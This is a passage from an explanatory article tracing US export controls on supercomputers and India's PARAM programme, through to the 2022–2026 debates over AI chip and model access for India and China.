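| February 2000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Congress tightened the rules once while controls were loosening, after Silicon Graphics and IBM sold computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without licences. It required exporters to announce any tier 3 sale above 2,000 MTOPS and gave officials ten days to object. The government could still block the sale of a computer of any speed if it suspected a link to weapons.

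### The auditors object

In a companion report, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), GAO criticized the reasoning behind the 1996 rules. It said the Stanford team had called computers below certain speeds uncontrollable but had not measured what control would cost. GAO also found the team's criteria vague. For example, the team suggested that tracking machines became difficult once a manufacturer had sold somewhere between 200 and several thousand. The team had also been asked to assess what countries such as India could do with the computers, but had not done so because the US government did not collect the data. Officials could not explain to GAO why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when their own study judged all computers below 4,000 MTOPS uncontrollable.

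The Commerce Department replied that it was replacing "a relic of the Cold War" and that computers were not the bottleneck in making weapons. GAO asked the department for evidence and got little beyond the Stanford study. GAO's criticisms of how the administration had made its decision were fair, but the Stanford team were right about the direction of the technology. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. In 1998 a follow-up Stanford paper, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past".

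GAO also examined the claim that controls had shifted sales to foreign vendors. The law defined foreign availability as an unrestricted supply of comparable goods from outside the United States, large enough to make the control ineffective. GAO found no such supply of computers above 2,000 MTOPS for tier 3 countries. American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign vendors there and said they competed mainly with one another. India built computers, but in small numbers and of lower quality. Energy Department officials believed that PARAM, which used American microprocessors, reached about 2,000 MTOPS, but India had refused to let them test one.

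This answer to Kjaer is weaker than it seems. GAO asked about the 1998 market, after the limits had gone up more than tenfold, whereas Cray had lost its Indian sale under the old rules. Cray also gave no evidence. It had merged into Silicon Graphics, which refused to meet the auditors during a criminal investigation. And a customer who builds a computer at home instead of importing one has not necessarily bought from a "foreign vendor", so GAO's question could easily miss a loss like Cray's.

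The estimate of 2,000 MTOPS was also going out of date. In 1998 C-DAC unveiled the PARAM 10000, with a claimed speed of 100 gigaflops. The MTOPS formula does not apply exactly to a cluster of computers, but a machine that fast would have been far above 2,000. In comments on a draft, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a US government body, made a point that fits this case well. It said that by selling computers and computer parts abroad, the United States helped create the foreign availability it worried about.

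### What India bought when it could

Indian buyers used their new access quickly. According to GAO, American companies shipped 19 high-performance computers to India without individual licences between January 1996 and September 1997. That was nearly two-thirds of the number of PARAMs C-DAC had sold in five years. The Indian Institute of Science, which had never received Cray no. 1205, installed machines from IBM and Digital. By 1998 Sun Microsystems wanted to supply computers to the Indian Institute of Technology, and Silicon Graphics wanted to supply them to a company that developed India's largest rocket engines. The Wisconsin Project's *Should We Sell Supercomputers to Algeria?* cites both proposed sales as reasons for alarm.

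Even BARC, the atomic research centre that had built the Anupam, wanted a Cray. H.K. Kaura, the head of its computer division, told Martin and Raghuram in 1996 that the centre had long planned to buy one, though it had not placed an order. His reasons were practical, as BARC's own parallel computers would need modification for the high-speed jobs he had in mind. As a nuclear laboratory, BARC would have needed a licence for anything above 2,000 MTOPS. The weather centre was also planning to buy another Cray.

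Bhatkar asked for protection. He said that Europe used its own supercomputers and the Americans had kept the Japanese out of their market, "so why do we allow them?" He suspected that the United States now wanted to stop an Indian industry from developing. C.K. Raju, a former C-DAC scientist, feared that Indian laboratories would neglect their own designs once they had Crays, and that Washington could then refuse them the next model. His warning is a reason to keep a domestic programme alive even when its machines are worse than the imports, partly as insurance against such a refusal.

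C-DAC kept going, but in a harder market. Down To Earth's *Giga-hit or mega-flop?*, written when the PARAM 10000 appeared, reported that American firms were said to be "dumping" computers in India at below-market prices, which the magazine took as a compliment to C-DAC. It also noted that each PARAM needed customised software, demand for such machines was small, and Indian software engineers were leaving, mainly for the United States. Silicon Graphics had already hired several key people from C-DAC.

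In 2018 India commissioned two large Cray computers for weather and climate work, Pratyush in Pune and Mihir at the forecasting centre that had received the guarded X-MP in 1989. Three decades after the refusal, India was building its own supercomputers but still buying Crays for weather forecasting, the work that had led to the original dispute.

### Parallel computers elsewhere

Indian laboratories had started on parallel computers before the refusal. Goodman and colleagues found engineers in Russia and China joining transputers and i860s into parallel computers at about the same time as C-DAC, and for a similar reason: their own industries could not make fast processors. Export controls applied to those countries too, so comparing them with India cannot isolate the effect of controls. But American companies, which faced no such controls, were also building nearly all their large parallel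 computers from workstation chips by 1995. By then a single-processor workstation could match a single-processor Cray Y-MP, the late-1980s successor to the X-MP. Cheap processors would have undercut a $10 million X-MP in Bangalore whether or not C-DAC existed.

C-DAC's later designs followed the same trend. C-DAC says it moved from purpose-built parallel machines to clusters because powerful workstations and fast networks had become available. The PARAM 9000 ran on processors from Sun, one of the companies the looser rules let into India.

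The refusals gave Indian government buyers a reason to accept an unfamiliar machine, but they did not create a processor industry in India. If American officials had also withheld the i860, C-DAC would have been left with the transputer, which it had already judged too weak.

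## The PARAM story in the debate on AI chips and models, 2022 to 2026

When C-DAC built its supercomputers, American controls restricted finished machines but left the processors on open sale. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale of processors to China, including AI accelerators such as Nvidia's A100, a type of graphics processing unit (GPU) that does most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. These rules did not target India, but two other American measures covered it over the next four years.

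### From chips to models

Kotasthane's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026), written for the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, traces the repeated changes in US rules on chip sales to China. Washington widened the controls in October 2023. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them, but the Trump administration banned it in April 2025, then allowed it again in July. Beijing responded by telling Chinese companies to stop buying it. In January 2026 Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25 percent surcharge. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes this as a move from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

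India came into the picture in January 2025 with the Framework for AI Diffusion, which sorted countries into three tiers, as the 1996 computer rules had sorted them into four. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, and China and Russia could buy almost none. India was in the middle tier, with a limit. Pradhan (2025), in *Computational Resource Control*, explains the unit of measurement, total processing performance (TPP). It works much like the old MTOPS:

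TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

India's basic allowance for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP. An Nvidia H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,840, so the allowance came to about 50,000 H100s. But Pradhan pointed out that the rule used the highest speed the manufacturer advertises. Nvidia advertises about twice the H100's normal speed for calculations that skip unneeded data, and on that reading India would have got only about 25,000.

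*Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (Sahu and Rao, 2025) listed several ways around the limit. An agreement between the two governments could double the allowance. An approved Indian company could install up to 320,000 H100s by 2027 outside the national limit, and orders of up to 1,700 a year per company needed no licence. A researcher writing in Business Standard expected large foreign companies to bring in thousands more for their own data centres. India's public AI programme was then planning for 10,000 to 18,000 chips.

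The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025. The Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* reports that the administration objected to the paperwork and to offending dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The withdrawal may be legally incomplete, because GAO, which had criticised the 1996 rules, considers it a rule that must go to Congress before it formally takes effect, according to *Build, Not Buy*, an article for Carnegie India (Bhandari, 2026). Business Today (2026) nevertheless reported in February that India faced no export restrictions on advanced AI chips.

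Four months later, on 12 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to block foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026). Bhandari writes that the order, an export control directive from the Commerce Department, covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic called it disproportionate but complied at once and worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Gupta (2026) reported in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* that Indian access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July, after 19 days. Mythos 5 remained available only to the original members of Project Glasswing, a programme for trusted partners.

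During the cut-off S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, was in Washington for a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains that India had joined in February. *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (ANI, 2026) quotes him as telling the Americans that "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". He left understanding that access would "not be an issue" for trusted partners. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary for economic affairs, was more guarded, promising a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models (ANI, *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks*, 2026), and neither man described a binding guarantee.

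The chip rules of November 2026 mostly do not affect India. webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (2026) lists Singapore, Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand as the countries for which exporters now need licences. According to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026), the rules are meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in overseas data centres. They might still matter to an Indian data centre that rented capacity to Chinese customers.

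### Who cites the supercomputer?

Explicit references to the supercomputer story seem to be rare in these arguments, though the Cray refusal seems an obvious example. The references come more from think tanks and opinion pages than from officials or scientists.

The fullest account is Goswami (2026), *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, also for Takshashila. Goswami sorts cases by how much of the supply chain the denying country controls and how far other countries cooperate. He calls American supercomputer controls on India a "Fragile Bloc", because American companies dominated the market but the restrictions were mostly unilateral. India therefore built its own machines and found other partners. Drawing on this case and the nuclear and space programmes, he warns governments to keep controls narrow, because broad ones give the target a strong reason to develop substitutes.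 He recommends that target countries sustain spending on their own research.

His history is shaky. He names neither Cray nor PARAM, dates the denial to the sanctions that followed India's nuclear tests of 1998, and presents C-DAC, which was already ten years old by then, as part of a national mission launched in 2015. A lack of cooperation is also a doubtful explanation for what happened, since Japan, the obvious alternative seller, had coordinated its rules with Washington. India got around the controls by buying chips.

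Sharma wrote *India's needs more supercomputers* in September 2024, just after three new machines called PARAM Rudra were inaugurated. He begins his account of India's growing computing capacity with the PARAM 8000 and argues for affordable computing for companies and government.

Ajai Chowdhry, a founder of the Indian computer company HCL, came close to the PARAM analogy. In DQIndia's *US imposing restrictions on import of GPUs to India*, he compared limits on GPUs to the old controls on space and atomic energy rather than to those on supercomputers. He said India had emerged successfully from the space and atomic energy controls with its own technologies. He wanted India to design chips using RISC-V, an open standard with no licence fees, and thought the country might create "our own Nvidia and AMD" within ten years.

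Many others argue for self-reliance without mentioning the supercomputer. Krishnan did not mention it in the remarks that ANI and Gupta reported. *When AI Ambitions Meet the Geopolitics of Compute*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes Brijesh Singh, a Maharashtra state official, telling a panel at the India AI Impact Summit that "people are using GPUs to control geopolitics". Pratyush Kumar, head of the Indian AI company Sarvam, said after the June order that countries should not confuse access with ownership, according to Business Today (2026). *Why Intel’s Chip Deal May Undercut India’s Push for Self-Reliance* (Arun, 2025) presents China as the model for India to copy. *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (Kumar, 2025), by an engineering professor in Illinois, uses the same reasoning to warn Washington, arguing that export controls had only pushed China to build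 its own AI hardware. China has probably displaced India as the standard example because it is much larger and the outcome is still open.

Not everyone supports self-reliance either. Outlook Business reported that Nandan Nilekani and N. Chandrasekaran, two of India's best-known business leaders, would rather see the country build applications than compete to make frontier models.

### Does denial create demand?

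The lesson people draw from PARAM is that export controls defeat their own purpose. The argument assumes that denial creates demand for a local product and the political will to pay for it, and that capable substitutes follow.

The June order certainly strengthened political will. Gupta reported that the IT ministry had begun testing critical software with other models, which Krishnan rated at 60 to 70 percent of Mythos's ability, and was speeding up work on Indian ones. But India's cabinet had approved the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme for computing capacity and Indian models, in March 2024, ten months before the Diffusion framework and more than two years before the order. Similarly, in the 1980s, Flosolver was running before Reagan had answered Gandhi. In both periods, American restrictions added urgency to existing plans.

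Demand is harder to direct. C-DAC's customers were largely public laboratories, which had reasons to accept an Indian machine. Today's users include thousands of private companies, which did not necessarily look for an Indian replacement when Fable 5 disappeared. Gupta found them evaluating GLM-5.2 and Qwen, Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. An American restriction thus created demand for Chinese products. Rising Kashmir's *GPUs are not interchangeable in the way the public conversation suggests* makes a related complaint about hardware. The IndiaAI Mission subsidises access to Nvidia's chips, so the companies that might one day buy an Indian chip are learning to want "the next NVIDIA card".

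Arun thinks it makes sense for America to keep supplying India with fairly advanced chips, because that removes the urgency of making them at home. Indian institutions bought American computers quickly once they could after 1996, which gives his view some support. If he is right, open sales hold back an Indian chip industry more effectively than a refusal would.

### Can the substitutes follow?

The second premise is much weaker for AI chips than it was for supercomputers. C-DAC bought its processors abroad and did the rest for less than $30 million. A country that cannot buy AI accelerators has to make them itself or persuade someone else to make them.

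The most advanced chips are made with machines that print circuits using extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes these machines. AI chips also need very fast memory, which manufacturers stack and place as close to the processor as possible. Costs have also grown. The Pioneer's *The supercomputer India borrowed from Japan* puts India's semiconductor programme at Rs 760 billion, about 2,000 times the budget of C-DAC's first mission before adjusting for inflation, and notes that the leading American AI companies spend more than that on data centres in a year.

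Software also makes Nvidia's chips hard to replace. Programmers use them through CUDA, a platform that Nvidia has developed over many years along with a large body of ready-made code. An analyst quoted by Business Today said that once a team has built around CUDA, switching becomes "slow, costly and operationally risky". A company with millions of lines of CUDA-dependent code faces a larger version of the problem C-DAC had when it tried to move a weather program written for a Cray.

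American allies also matter more now. C-DAC could get its transputers from Britain. Goswami notes that the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have joined the United States in restricting China's access to chipmaking technology, although he considers the cooperation far from smooth.

AI models differ from chips because copying software costs almost nothing. Goswami observes that after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023, nobody could take them back. At the summit in India, Martin Willcox of the software company Teradata said that open models often trail the leading commercial ones by only a few months. A user who loses access to a commercial model can therefore find a fairly good substitute quickly, without a national mission.

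But most people use the leading commercial models over the internet, on computers they don't control. The June order resembles the guarded room in New Delhi more than the refusal of the X-MP/24, because it also restricted access by nationality. Unlike the weather centre, which knew the terms in advance, Anthropic's foreign customers lost a working tool overnight.

The purpose of the controls has also changed. In 1987 American officials wanted to keep weapons designers and Soviet agents away from a particular machine, and guards could do that. The chip controls on China are meant to limit its AI capability as a whole, so no group of users can be treated as harmless. A delay also matters more now, because a new AI model can be out of date within months. The dispute over Cray no. 1205 delayed India's access to an already ageing machine by about a year. Kotasthane estimates that the chip controls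 may have gained the United States two to three years in the most advanced chipmaking, and Goswami expects significant gains for three to five years.

### What has happened in China

China is the best current test of the argument, since it has far more money, engineers and customers than India had in 1988.

The controls have worked so far in chipmaking. Kotasthane reported in April 2026 that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was stuck at the 7-nanometre generation because it lacked extreme ultraviolet machines, while its Taiwanese rival TSMC had moved to 3 nanometres and beyond. (Smaller numbers mean newer generations, which fit more circuits on a chip.) Arun had written four months earlier that Chinese companies had developed most of the equipment for advanced chips but were still refining it to catch up, so the two accounts conflict less than they first appear to.

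The controls have had much less effect on AI models. DeepSeek and Kimi, from two Chinese laboratories, compete with the best American systems, and Kotasthane concludes that the reasoning he calls "deny chips, deny AI" has failed at its last step. Chinese companies made up for weaker hardware by using plentiful electricity to run more of it, and by using better algorithms. One method, mixture of experts, reduces computation by dividing a model into parts and using only some of them for each piece of text. Kotasthane also cites Huawei's 2025 revenue of 881 billion yuan, but Huawei also sells phones and telecom equipment, so the figure is weak evidence about AI chips.

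DeepSeek's models are weaker evidence for the PARAM lesson than they look, because the company did not rely on Chinese substitutes for American chips. Sahu and Rao write that it had a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s and reportedly used the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s for R1, the model that made it famous. If so, the American controls came too late or let chips through, which is a different failure from creating a rival chip industry.

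Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *China university buys Nvidia H200 AI chips despite US export restrictions* (2026) reported that a university on the American trade blacklist had bought them. A week later, the newspaper's *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* (2026) reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of Hopper chips to China in a single quarter, before the shipments stopped. An expert in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026) said that Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia faced the new curbs because they had served as transshipment networks. Buyers probably wouldn't go to this much trouble if they could get equally good chips in China.

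Kotasthane concludes that chip denial works narrowly. He thinks it still makes some sense to restrict the best chipmaking machines, but not the chips themselves. His claim about the chips seems too strong. He concedes that at least some Chinese AI companies are probably short of computing power, and if their best models depend on American chips, cutting off the supply could still slow them down.

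Goswami predicts that China will have chips good enough for most civilian and military uses by 2030, and parity within a decade or so. That is possible, but the Indian precedent suggests that replacing an import takes a long time even when the processors can be bought. An Indian computer did not take over the weather centre's forecasts until more than ten years after the Cray arrived.

### Indian servers and imported chips

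India's supercomputers still combine Indian design with foreign processors. A government answer to the Parliament of India lists 37 machines under the National Supercomputing Mission, with a combined speed of about 39 petaflops, or 39 million gigaflops. Ten more are to follow, including one of 20 petaflops. C-DAC designed the servers for the PARAM Rudra machines around chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The cooling, the network and much of the software are Indian. According to the Press Information Bureau, C-DAC has tested its network, Trinetra, at 100 gigabits a second in a Rudra machine in Pune, and plans to double the speed for the 20-petaflop system. According to Goswami, about half of the mission's content is Indian.

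The IndiaAI Mission depends on imports even more. Its budget is Rs 103.7 billion, including about Rs 45.7 billion for computing capacity. It set out to assemble 10,000 GPUs and had about 38,000 by late 2025. That total would have been within the Diffusion limit as usually read, though perhaps not on Pradhan's stricter reading. Business Today reports that most of the chips are Nvidia's. Sarvam used imported H100s and Nvidia's software to train its leading models, including the 105-billion-parameter model that Kotasthane calls the first Indian model trained from scratch at that scale.

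Bhandari thinks this is the wrong way to spend money, because "compute purchased is not the same as capability built". India's strategy assumes the country will always be able to buy chips and use foreign models, and he takes the Diffusion framework and the June order as proof that it may not. Imported hardware also stays expensive, however fairly the government shares it out. His model is ASML, which was a distant third in its market in the 1990s. It worked with the lens maker Zeiss, joined a European research consortium in 1998 and won support from Intel, which wanted more than one supplier. Bhandari suggests that India look for a similar niche in advanced packaging, which joins several chips and their memory into one unit. Some parts need only 65-nanometre technology, and most American controls apply to other stages of production.

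This strategy differs from PARAM's. C-DAC built a replacement for something India could not buy. ASML relied on foreign partners throughout and built something that others could not do without. A packaging industry would not give India its own AI chips, but it might make other countries more reluctant to cut India off.

Kotasthane argues that India should buy more of its AI technology and build less, because it cannot produce every layer in the foreseeable future. He wants India to negotiate reliable supplies through Pax Silica and pay for open software that lets programs run on any maker's chips. He would reserve fully Indian-controlled systems for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, and would start even those from existing open models. He also thinks India should be wary of supporting American controls on China, because competing Chinese models give it more choice. This policy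 would cost much less than Bhandari's and could begin sooner, but it would leave India exposed if the supply of new chips stopped.

India is also spreading its risks. In July 2026 it signed an agreement that lets its researchers use a Japanese government supercomputer, while India helps Japan with its shortage of software engineers. The Pioneer's columnist supports the deal but admits that India may simply have come to depend on two foreign suppliers of computing power instead of one.

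India still has no GPU of its own, as ThePrint's *Lack of an indigenous GPU is a stumbling block* reported in August 2026. Rising Kashmir cites a promise of one by 2029. India has plenty of chip designers, but Kotasthane counted only one commercial chip factory in the country, and it was still under construction. The first Indian GPU will therefore probably be made abroad, and its designers will need permission from the host country's government, and perhaps from Washington, to obtain it.
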